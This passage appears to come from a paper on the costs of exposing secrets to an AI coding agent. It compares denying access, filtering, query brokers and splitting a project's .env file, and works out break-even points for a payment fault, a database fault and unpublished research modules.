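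The best approach for the database password depends on the task. Fixing the payment fault doesn't require the password, so the developer can deny access at no cost. During a database fault, denial alone would stop most of the work, and with these numbers filtering alone would be cheaper than both. But $20 per task is still expensive. A broker that runs approved queries brings W down to $3 and makes denial the better choice again. Customer records would still reach the provider in the query results, so the developer might do better to give the agent a practice database with invented customers and its own password, which would be worth about as little as the test key.

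Splitting the file matters more here than the choice of filter. While all three secrets are in one `.env`, S for the payment task is $71, and denying access costs $5 of work because it hides the test key. Filtering alone costs $28.40, and using both defences together costs $7.84. After the split, the developer can filter the test key and deny access to the other two secrets, for a total of $3.20 ($0.40 + $0.80 + $2.00). If the split takes $10 of the developer's time, the savings cover that by the third task.

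It also makes the paper's choice about project files much easier. Once the live key and the database password are outside the project, the harness can hide them based on their location, like any other login key. The remaining `.env` holds only the test key, so leaving it readable risks very little.

Roy's unpublished modules don't allow such a split when the agent has to edit them. A filter can't reliably recognise a paraphrase of them, so m is close to 1 and the break-even point is close to (1 − d)S. If the agent's help is worth less than that, the research group should deny it access to the modules. If the help is worth more, the group has to accept the exposure or run the model on its own hardware.
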